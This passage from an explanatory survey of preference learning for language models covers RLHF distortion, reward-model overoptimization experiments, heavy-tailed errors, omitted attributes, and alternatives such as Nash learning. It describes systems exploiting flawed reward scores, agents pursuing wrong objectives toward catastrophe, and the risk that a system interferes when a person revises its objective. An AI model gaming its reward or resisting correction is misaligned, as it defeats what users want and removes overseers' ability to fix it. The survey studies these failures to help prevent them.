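|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| C | 1 | 0 | Almost 1 |

Suppose almost every comparison includes C. Against C, A wins about 2.7 times in 10,000. B wins about 3.5 times in 10,000 because the three people almost always choose it, so the reward model scores B above A. C gets by far the highest score, but the starting model almost never gives it, and the limit prevents training from changing that. Training therefore chooses B over A, although A's average utility is more than 300 times as high. About 73 percent of people would choose A over B directly, but the data contain too few of those comparisons to affect the scores.

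These figures are for the worst population the assumptions allow, and ordinary training may lose far less. The exponential result also holds only when the compared answers differ greatly from those the starting model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared answers come from the starting model, which is closer to common practice. The distortion can be unbounded when a developer selects the two answers in a pair together instead of drawing each independently.

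The theorem also assumes a way of comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Since β is the same for everyone, someone who chooses more consistently counts as having stronger preferences. A careful annotator with little at stake would therefore count for more than a hurried one with a lot at stake.

### Guarantees for groups

A system can have a high average utility and still serve one group badly. Suppose half of all users value only answer A and the other half value only answer B. Any system that treats everyone alike gives an average utility of 0.5, while a system that has information about each user's group can give everyone the answer they prefer and reach an average of 1. The usual distortion measure does not include this loss because it compares a method only with the best system that treats everyone alike.

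Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use information about users' groups to train one system that can answer different users differently. With enough data, every group gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole, even though the groups may overlap and each person makes only one comparison. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite answer that the system can give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

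They tested the method with people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate one comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This is a small test, and the method requires the groups and each user's membership to be specified in advance. It can still miss a need that cuts across the chosen groups.

Language may be one useful way to group people. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka et al., 2026) analyzed about 89,000 Arena votes in 116 languages. Rankings fitted to votes in one language or language family separated the models much more sharply than rankings fitted to randomly chosen votes. Ranking models separately for each language family moved the top five models by an average of 5 to 14 places.

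Some of their other evidence is weaker. They report that nearly two thirds of decisive votes cancel out, with a vote for one model offset by a vote for the other. But if the better model won two thirds of the votes in every pair, two thirds of the votes would cancel even if everyone had the same tastes and chose noisily. They also find that 5 rankings fit over 96 percent of votes reasonably well, compared with 21 percent for the single global ranking. But a vote counts as fitted if any of the 5 rankings predicts it, so two opposite rankings could fit most votes without describing any real group.

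### What one comparison per person reveals

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) points out that developers typically don't record which annotator made which comparison, so they may learn as little as one bit about each person. If votes between A and B split evenly, one vote per person can't distinguish a group where everyone is indifferent from one where half desperately need A and the other half desperately need B.

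A second comparison from each person can help if the developer knows both came from the same person. If we ask everyone the same question twice, indifferent people who answer independently each time contradict themselves about half the time, while people with strong needs almost never do. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that two comparisons per person can reveal the full mix of preferences in a population, if those preferences have a suitably simple structure. But the training method has to use the links between a person's answers. Standard RLHF and Nash learning don't, so the lower limit on their distortion remains even with more comparisons per person.

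Knowing the mix also lets a developer aim for something other than the highest average. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a developer who cares about equality would choose the first.

### The case for a single function

A system often has to act in one way for everyone. A chatbot, for example, has to answer a new user before it knows anything about her. If it refuses dangerous requests from most people but grants them to a few, anyone can get the information from those few. When people disagree about how the system should act, some rule must settle the disagreement, and Arrow's theorem shows that every rule based only on people's rankings of the options has some flaw.

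Averages can also be defended as impartial. Harsanyi imagined someone choosing for a society without knowing which of its members she would be. If she had an equal chance of being each person and maximized expected utility, she would choose the option with the highest average utility. John Rawls argued that she should protect the worst-off person instead. In the Pell Grant example, she would choose the grant information under either rule, so the error comes from counting votes as if they measured utility, not from averaging.

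Pooling judgments works best when people disagree because some of them are mistaken. Condorcet proved that if each person is more likely than not to be right and their errors are independent, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. If 101 annotators each have a 60 percent chance of picking the more accurate answer, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But a 60–40 vote looks the same whether the 40 percent made a mistake or need something different. More time and better tools should reduce disagreement caused by mistakes, but not disagreement caused by different needs.

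## What happens to the errors when the function is maximized?

A reward model with mostly small errors can still lead to bad choices, because searching for the highest score favors options whose scores are too high. How much this matters depends on how hard the system searches, how large the rare errors are, and whether the function leaves out something people care about.

### Choosing the highest score

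Suppose a reward model scores 100 responses to a question. The responses' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. The highest of the 100 scores will be about 3.5 on average, but the true value of that response will average only about 1.8. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any high score is error.

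*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions. It occurs even if the estimate for each option is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the option that is really best, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

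The disappointment grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good, the chosen one's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and by 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the options really differ. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the best option wins 73 percent of the time. (The original article put this disappointment at only 0.22, an error that Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.)

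A response can fall short of its score and still be a good choice. One worth 1.8 is much better than a random one, which is worth 0 on average. Halving every score corrects for the overestimate without changing the ranking, but if some scores are less reliable than others, the correction can change the choice. A score of 3 with an error of standard deviation 1 implies an average true value of 1.5. A score of 4 with an error of standard deviation 2 implies only 0.8, because the error accounts for four fifths of the variance. Smith and Winkler recommend a correction of this kind, but Ben-Haim asks where one would get the probability distributions it requires. For a reward model, these distributions are hardest to estimate for unusual responses, where there is the least data.

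### When a few errors are enormous

Half of the gain is real in this example because very large errors are so rare. When true values and errors both follow bell curves, a response that scores 10 most likely has a true value of 5 and an error of 5.

Now suppose that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. The chance of an error above 10 is then 1 in 1,000, while the chance of a true value above 5 combined with an error above 5 is less than 1 in 400 million. So almost every response that scores 10 is an ordinary one with a huge error.

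A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a system that picks at random among all responses scoring above some threshold. It proves that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually removes the whole gain, leaving the chosen responses no better on average than random ones. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold makes the chosen responses better without limit.

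Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed errors can also make RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model ineffective. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence. To compute it, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained model is than the starting model to give a response, and average this over the trained model's responses. In the example, one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A model that gives such responses 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points of average score. Its KL divergence is about 0.15, compared with 3.6 for choosing the best of 100 responses. If it instead gives responses with errors above a million, once in every 100,000 responses, it still gains 10 points, and its divergence falls to 0.0003. The average score can therefore rise a great deal while the responses are, on average, no more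 useful than before.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem to have this problem. For one with 7 billion parameters, the scores of 16,000 generated texts roughly followed a bell curve. The researchers also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Outputting the highest-scoring string 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, a very small gain for such a large divergence. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. Other sources of reward may well be heavy-tailed, such as the profits of an AI system that trades stocks, since financial returns are known to have heavy tails.

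Light tails are also not enough if the size of the error depends on the true value. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible responses exactly, but its errors on middling responses, those with true values between −1 and 1, have a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every true value. Yet a score of 10 almost always belongs to a middling response, because true values of 10 are far rarer than errors of 9 or more. However hard the system searches, it gets responses worth at most about 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that experiments find harm from too much maximization even with light-tailed scores because error and value are somehow dependent.

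### Values that the function leaves out

Errors can also be systematic. A program that weighs rent and space as Nora does, but leaves out her commute, will accept any increase in the commute for one more square meter. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem with a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a system that maximizes only some of them.

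Their example is a recommender system. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and adds the four together. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The system maximizes only revenue and engagement, because they are easier to measure. These amounts fit the example if no attribute can fall below zero:

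| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Maximization helps at first, because the site starts with too little revenue and engagement. After the halfway point, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each further gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the function includes.

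In the table, the final loss is modest because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as one likes under these conditions:

- The person is better off with more of any attribute, but more of any attribute also uses up more of the shared limit.
- The system's objective increases with every attribute it includes, and it omits at least one.
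- The system keeps going until its objective is as high as possible.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad for the person. Diminishing returns, together with costs that don't vanish, are usually enough for this.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

When these conditions hold, it doesn't matter which attributes the designer leaves out. The first condition is the most doubtful for chatbots. Length and clarity do compete for the same resources, but correct spelling and accurate medical advice hardly do, so rewarding one of those two need not reduce the other. A reward model also takes the whole response as input, so its score can in principle reflect anything in it. The score leaves out whatever the annotators didn't notice or couldn't see, such as how a year of conversations will affect a lonely user.

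*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the worry to systems much more capable than people. Marklund and colleagues consider a system that knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed score based only on outcomes. A coding agent that acts at random is unlikely to bring down an energy grid, because even getting a software change accepted takes skill. A very capable agent that pursues the wrong score could do far more damage. They prove that, under their conditions, such a score leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces good outcomes.

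The argument assumes that skillfully pursuing an arbitrary goal is much worse than acting without any knowledge. That is plausible for an agent that can reshape the world, but not for a program that chooses between two summaries.

### Why a good average fit is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average accuracy on comparisons like those in its training data. But maximizing the reward changes which responses the system gives, and so which of the reward model's errors matter.

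Suppose a reward model scores 9,999 of every 10,000 responses perfectly and overrates the remaining one by 10 points. Its average error is only 0.001 points. If all the responses are really equally good except the overrated one, which is harmful, the chance of getting the harmful response depends on the search:

| Method | Chance of the harmful response |
|---|---|
| One random response | 0.01% |
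| Best of 100 | 1% |
| Best of 10,000 | 63% |
| RLHF with a penalty of β = 2 | 1.5% |
| RLHF with a penalty of β = 1 | 69% |

The last two rows use the earlier formula for the best model RLHF can produce, in which the starting probability is multiplied by e^(reward/β). When β is 1, the multiplier is about 22,000, which more than outweighs odds of 1 in 10,000. Halving the penalty turns a rare failure into the usual response, even though the reward model and its average error don't change.

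Errors can also come from a regular pattern in the training data rather than a freak accident like this one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of a reward model that learns to reward length because longer answers are always better in its training data. Training against that reward model then produces answers longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen models give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

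For the same reason, the small average misfit that Xing measured in votes between chatbots does not limit the harm that could come from training a model to raise a score. Training could favor the kinds of response where the misfit is concentrated.

### Experiments on overoptimization

Overoptimization means pushing a fitted score so far that the true objective stops improving or gets worse. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as common in the training of language models. Measuring it is expensive because researchers need many human judgments to track the true objective.

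In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labeled as preferred. The researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then maximized the proxies' scores, either by picking the highest-scoring of up to 60,000 responses or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

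The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. Two simple formulas fitted the gold scores, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy:

- Choosing the best of many responses: gain = d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

According to the formula for choosing the best response, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after looking at searches of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to those results afterward.

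Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training a larger language model didn't worsen overoptimization. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance.

If the proxies' only fault had been independent, normally distributed errors, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the training data.

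This design leaves out the loss that comes from forcing people's preferences into one score. The gold model was a single score, so its rankings were complete, had no cycles and didn't depend on which other options were available. A proxy with enough capacity and data could have matched it exactly. The experiment therefore measures the harm from an imperfect copy of a utility function. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture the mismatch between annotators' labels and what people want.

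DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it produces similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Quality here means how often GPT-4 preferred a response to the human-written one. Correcting for length changed the results but did not stop the overoptimization, and may have made it worse. GPT-4's preferences don't have to fit a single score, and any mismatch may have contributed to the decline, but the study can't separate that effect from other errors.

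In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the 2022 design with newer models to learn how the highest gain a developer can reach depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train a proxy. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each.

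The peak gain grew very slowly, roughly in line with the square root of log M. In their theoretical model, if every comparison is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by only 37 percent. The formula explained between 95 and 99 percent of the variation in the peaks. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that growth is slow.

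Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels by replacing the gold model's fixed choices with random ones drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of the labels. Growth was still slow, although the formula for it fitted slightly less well. This test isolates the effect of noise but not of misfit, because labels drawn this way fit a single score by construction.

### Misfit alone can produce the same curve

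More comparisons can remove noise but not misfit, and Xing's example of three responses that get uneven attention suggests that misfit alone can cause overoptimization. The true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but the best Bradley–Terry fit puts B above A however much data there is. In the version where people choose A over B 60 percent of the time, the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C.

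Suppose the starting model gives each response a third of the time, and a developer uses these scores in RLHF. Weakening the penalty β has the following effect:

| Penalty | Gives A | Gives B | Gives C | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| β = 1 | 40% | 45% | 15% | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| β = 1/3 | 40% | 58% | 2% | 1.04 | 1.38 |
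| β = 1/10 | 23% | 77% | Almost 0% | 1.08 | 1.23 |
| β close to 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.11 | 1.00 |

The average true value rises and then falls back to where it started, while the fitted score rises throughout. The experiments showed a similar pattern, but here data is not scarce, and the system only gives responses that people have compared. At first, training helps by removing C, which correctly has the lowest score. After that, it can only shift from A to B, which lowers the average true value.

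The example doesn't show how often this happens with real preferences. Researchers could find out by using a gold standard that isn't a single score, such as a simulated population with known cycles or uneven attention. They could then compare the results with those for a single-score gold standard with the same amount of noise.

### What limits the damage, and what it costs

Every method below reduces some of these losses, but each gives up something in return.

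**Penalties and early stopping.** The simplest protection is to stop optimizing before the true objective starts to fall. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty did little more than end the improvement sooner. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score, which stood in for the true objective, was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

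Stopping too early also gives up real improvements. A developer can't tell when to stop from the proxy's score, because it rises both before and after the peak, and in Wu's study it rose even when the labels carried no information. Finding the peak takes new human judgments during training. Aouad and colleagues instead propose a limit on KL divergence that grows with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. When a system picks the best of N responses, N can therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. But a developer can't directly observe how many comparisons are relevant to a new prompt, and the theory assumes that true rewards follow a bell-shaped distribution.

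A developer can pause training, ask people to compare the model's latest responses, and train a new reward model on the comparisons. Gao and colleagues calculate that if their constants stay the same across rounds, splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds raises the final gold score by b × d × log k. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The new comparisons correct errors on responses that used to be rare, but they don't remove the ordinary optimizer's curse, and each round needs more human work.

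Another option is to train an ensemble of several reward models and use their average or lowest score. Aouad and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which ensembles reduced overoptimization, though the title of one says they do not eliminate it.

The example with 100 responses shows why the benefit varies. With one reward model, the chosen response is worth about 1.8. Averaging five models with independent errors raises that to 2.3. If the five models share half of their error variance, the value is 2.0, and if they share all of it, averaging doesn't help. Errors from misfit are shared. With enough data, five Bradley–Terry models trained on the same comparisons would all place B above A in Xing's example. An ensemble also takes several times as much compute to train and run.

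A satisficing system accepts any response that scores above a threshold instead of looking for the highest score. In the example with bell-shaped errors, a response picked at random from the top 10 percent is worth about 1.2 on average, compared with 1.8 for the best of 100. But a response that occurs once in 10,000 and has a hugely inflated score is picked only about once in 1,000 choices. This protection disappears if the developer raises the threshold too far, as Kwa and colleagues' theorem on heavy-tailed errors shows.

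Capping the score limits how much any single error can count. This works well if extreme scores are always mistakes. But if a few outcomes really are far better or worse than the rest, the system will ignore the difference. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading system with capped rewards would have no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a large one.

**Protecting what the function omits.** In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, maximization is safe if the system leaves every omitted attribute unchanged and its objective assigns the correct value to the others. But the designer would then have to protect attributes that nobody has listed. A cruder rule that limits how much the system can change the world would also block many useful actions.

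They also consider letting a person revise the objective at regular intervals. If she always includes the attributes that matter most to her at that moment, small steps are certain to help, provided the system doesn't waste resources. If it can waste them, it could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before she has time to react, and the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Even a system that doesn't waste resources has to work slowly enough for her to notice what is changing, and it must not interfere when she revises its objective.

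## What can replace a single utility function, and at what cost?

Limits on optimization contain the damage from a flawed utility function but leave the function in place. Other proposals replace it with something that can express what one number per option can't, but each needs more data, stronger assumptions or an extra rule for making decisions.

| Replacement | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
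| Several rankings | Choices that change with the situation | Fits any choices at all unless something fixes when each ranking applies |
| A list of objectives | Gaps in preferences, and reasons for a choice | Leaves many options unranked until somebody sets a trade-off |
| Preferences between pairs | Cycles | May answer at random, and still ignores how much a choice matters |
| A better model of the chooser | Mistakes and the effects of similarity | Rests on assumptions that choices alone can't test |
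| Norms for a social role | Standards that don't depend on what one person wants | Somebody has to agree on the norms and weigh them |

### One ranking per situation

In a 1957 example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Two rankings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The diner may think a kitchen that serves frog's legs can be trusted to cook a steak well.

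*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) proves that if any ranking may apply to any menu, N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices among N options. With three flats, two are enough. If Nora doesn't pick B when all three are available, the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A can explain all her choices, because each flat in a pair ranks above the other in one of them.

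The general proof works the same way. Take an option b that she doesn't pick from the full menu. For every other option, write a ranking with that option first and b second. If she picks something other than b, the ranking with her pick first explains it. If she picks b, some option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking with the missing option first explains it.

A theory that fits every pattern of choices predicts nothing. But Kalai and colleagues also proved that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain shrinks to zero. So if two rankings explain someone's choices from many menus of many options, that is evidence that the choices have structure.

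The number of rankings is still a crude measure, as they acknowledge. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine needs ten rankings for a list of 1,000 wines, although one sentence describes the habit. The rule for switching between rankings is more useful than their number for predicting choices from a new menu.

Developers can apply the same idea to groups of people by fitting several sets of Bradley–Terry scores at once. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that this predicts the choices of language models better than one noisy ranking does, though language models may not behave like people. Hidden groups are also hard to find. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if the annotators were spread equally over all six possible rankings.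 Asking annotators for the best of the three distinguishes the two cases, because B is never chosen in the first and is chosen a third of the time in the second. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify hidden groups in general, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

### A list of objectives

A system can also keep rent, size and commute as separate numbers. One flat beats another only if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. A flat at €950 with 50 m² and a 40-minute commute loses to B on every count, so Nora can rule it out. None of A, B and C beats another, so this rule leaves all three unranked.

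Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it shows a person where the hard choices are instead of hiding them in a total. But a system that has to choose needs a further rule. It chooses A if it gives the commute absolute priority, and B if it looks for the cheapest flat within 40 minutes of work.

Adding up the three numbers with fixed weights can never make B the best option. Moving from A to B saves €100 a month and adds 15 m² for 25 more minutes of commuting. Moving from B to C saves €200 for the same extra space and commuting time, so any weights that make the first move worthwhile make the second even more so. A single utility function could still choose B if it counted each extra minute more heavily as the commute got longer, so the limitation comes from the fixed weights rather than from using a single function. Keeping the three numbers as a list at least lets people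 look at the options before choosing a formula.

Most reward functions in reinforcement learning add up a reward for each moment, so they can't value keeping a promise unless the description of the present moment includes the fact that the promise was made. Lists don't solve this problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest notations that describe sequences of events. They also warn against making a notation too expressive, since a complete record of a person's comparisons between possible futures would be enormous and give little guidance about anything new.

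### Comparisons as a game

Nash learning does not score individual responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to predict how often people prefer one response to another. The paper then sets up a game in which two players each choose a strategy for responding and win when people prefer their response. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Because the game treats both players alike, an equilibrium strategy wins at least half the time against any other.

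In Nora's imagined cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. A player who always offers A loses 70 percent of the time to one who always offers C. The solution is to offer each flat a third of the time. Against an opponent who always offers A, this wins

(50 + 30 + 70) / 3 = 50 percent

of the time, and the same holds against B and C.

Now suppose A beats B 90 percent of the time, B beats C 70 percent and C beats A 60 percent. The equilibrium offers A with probability 2/7, B with 1/7 and C with 4/7, because each flat's share is proportional to how far the contest between the other two is from 50-50. C gets the largest share because it beats A, the flat that an opponent would otherwise offer, even though C's average win rate is 45 percent and A's is 65 percent. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) call Nash learning pessimistic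 for this reason. It is designed to do well against an opponent who exploits every weakness, but a person asking a chatbot for help is not trying to do that.

When one answer beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium always gives that answer. In Xing's example of uneven attention, that answer is A, although the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. Nash learning does not help the students who need the Pell Grant, because the essay tips still win most comparisons.

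Munos and colleagues argue that the method also reflects a divided population better. In their example, three groups each have a firm view about one pair of answers and no view about the other two pairs, and together their views form a cycle. If the first group makes up 32 percent of people and the others 34 percent each, the equilibrium gives the three answers 34, 34 and 32 percent of the time, while RLHF without a penalty always gives the same answer. If the first group grows to 36 percent and the others shrink to 32 percent each, each answer's share in the equilibrium changes by at most 4 points, while RLHF switches to a different answer.

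Randomizing is reasonable for matters of taste. It is much less so for medical advice, where two people with the same question would get different answers by luck, or for dangerous requests, where anyone refused could ask again. It also works less well than knowing who is asking: Nora, Omar and Petra would each get their favorite answer a third of the time, while a system that recognized them could give it every time.

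### Playing against oneself

Because the game is symmetric, a developer can train one model against itself. In 2024, Gokul Swamy and colleagues proposed a method in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, and the reward for each is the share of the others it beats. The method needs no reward model or second player.

When preferences form a cycle, a model trained by self-play can switch from answer A to C, then to B, then back to A. Its average behavior over time can approach the equilibrium even if its current behavior doesn't, but storing many past versions of a large language model takes a lot of space. Munos and colleagues instead train the model against a mixture of its current and starting versions. They prove that the latest version itself approaches the equilibrium if training penalizes moving away from the starting model.

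Munos and colleagues tried this on summarizing text, with a large Google model as the judge. The best of six mixtures beat a model trained by RLHF in about 60 percent of comparisons, and the other five beat it in 28 to 56 percent. Plain self-play won 49 percent of its comparisons. They say they didn't aim to show that either approach is better, and a fair comparison would be difficult because the two rely on different learned models of preference.

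Theory also suggests that the choice of method often matters little. Koriyama and Liang study Nash learning and their own method, which repeatedly replaces a response with another, favoring those that people prefer to the current one. If the cyclic component is small, both methods end up close to RLHF that uses each response's average preference as its reward, and differ from it by nearly the same correction. The first round of training reproduces RLHF, and the second adds most of the correction. But their result requires the cyclic component to be small for every pair of responses, which the low average in the Arena votes doesn't establish.

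### Adding a cyclic part to the score

A model that reads two responses at a time also makes ranking slow. Ranking 64 responses this way means judging 2,016 pairs, whereas a reward model computes 64 scores. General preference models avoid most of this extra computation by giving each response a short list of numbers and calculating preferences from the lists.

The simplest version represents each response as a direction on a circle, and the log-odds of choosing one over another equal the sine of the angle from the first to the second. If Nora's flats are 120 degrees apart, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or about 70 percent of the time, which almost exactly matches her cycle. Like Fishburn's function for pairs of lotteries, the formula changes sign when the two options are swapped.

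No fourth flat on the circle can beat all three, because a direction beats only the directions in the half-circle ahead of it, and no half-circle contains all three flats. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding dimensions helps, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is still some cycle for which no option can beat every member.

They therefore add an ordinary score, so that the log-odds are the difference between two scores plus a cyclic part. If the fourth flat scores 2 points above the others and the cyclic part can't exceed 1, it beats each of them at least 73 percent of the time, and the cycle among the other three remains. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) had already combined a term for strength with one for interactions to predict elections and online games.

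Huang and colleagues compared the approaches on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick good answers out of four.

| Type of preference model | Average with 2 billion parameters | Average with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Best general preference model | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Score plus cyclic part | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The gains over the best rival are 1.23 and 0.85 points. Some of that may be luck, since removing design features the researchers expected to help raised the average in 3 of 12 cases, once by 0.58 points. Ranking a correct answer above a wrong one doesn't require cyclic preferences, so the gains aren't evidence that people have them.

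The researchers then used the preference models to train a chatbot by self-play. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, with a GPT-4 model as the judge, their full method won 46.8 percent of comparisons, against 40.9 percent when the preference model had only scores. The full method still relied mostly on the scores, because it phases in the cyclic part. By the researchers' formula, the cyclic part has no weight in the first round, 29 percent of its full weight in the second and 42 percent in the third. On another benchmark, phasing it in did 1.75 points better than using it at full weight throughout.

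By contrast, flexible models that can represent cycles hardly improved predictions in the tests on Arena votes. The two findings are compatible because the Arena compares whole chatbots over many questions, while Huang and colleagues compare individual responses. Neither finding suggests that cycles account for much of what a single score misses.

Average accuracy can hide cycles, though. In a toy example by Duan and colleagues, a model without cycles gets two of eight match-ups wrong, but its accuracy falls only from 66.7 to 64.6 percent because those two pairs played just three games each, with a result of 2 to 1. Three games are too few to distinguish a real cycle from chance, and a flexible model fitted to them could easily learn a cycle that isn't there.

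### Better models of the chooser

Another repair keeps one score per option but lets the random disturbances to different options be correlated. If the disturbances to two options have a correlation of ρ, the spread of their difference is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so people choose the higher-scoring option more often for the same gap in scores. A correlation of about 0.47 would roughly account for the Arena votes between versions of one chatbot, which were 1.37 times as decisive as the versions' scores implied. A correlation near 1 between the disturbances to the two nearly identical buses would account for the choices between them and the car.

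Bakshi and colleagues found that, on votes held back from the fitting, plain scores put the odds between related chatbots about 9 percent too close to even. A correction with four to six extra numbers roughly halved this error. When they kept those numbers fixed and applied them to newly released models, any improvement in the odds was too small to establish. The correction also requires information about which options are similar. Company and version names provide this for chatbots, but for two answers to a question, someone has to decide which similarities count, as with the three paths to the park.

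Resource-rational models explain people's mistakes differently, by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work that explains several biases this way. For instance, people who can imagine only a few outcomes may do well to think of the extreme ones, even if this makes them overestimate how likely those outcomes are.

Suppose again that Nora stays with an electricity supplier that charges her €300 a year more than another would. With a resource-rational model, we might infer that she cares about the €300 but expected an evening of comparing tariffs to save her only €20. The model would then predict that she switches once somebody shows her the comparison, whereas a model that assumes she stays because she likes her supplier would not.

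Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that such models can avoid the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found between values and decision procedures. The models do exclude the perfect minimizer, but only by assuming that people are trying to get what they want, which is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said any system needs. An analyst who is free to choose how heavily a model penalizes thinking can also explain almost any choice. In these models, a slow decision is better evidence of what a person values because she thought about it longer, whereas methods that measure strength of preference with the drift-diffusion model take it as a sign that she hardly prefers one option to the other. Most resource-rational models also keep a single utility function, so they may separate mistakes from values without representing gaps in preferences.

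### Norms instead of preferences

All of these replacements still aim at what people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question the aim itself. They reject four claims that they find behind most work on AI alignment:

- People approximately maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
- Rational agents maximize expected utility, and developers should design and analyze AI systems by that standard.
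- Aligning a system with one person means satisfying her preferences.
- Aligning a system with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

On their view, people construct preferences from values and reasons, and the reasons carry over to new situations better than the preferences do. If Nora prefers flat A because of the commute and then starts working from home, we can tell from her reason that the ranking is out of date. They propose modeling a choice in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, weighs the standards against each other as far as she can, and then acts on a ranking that may have gaps.

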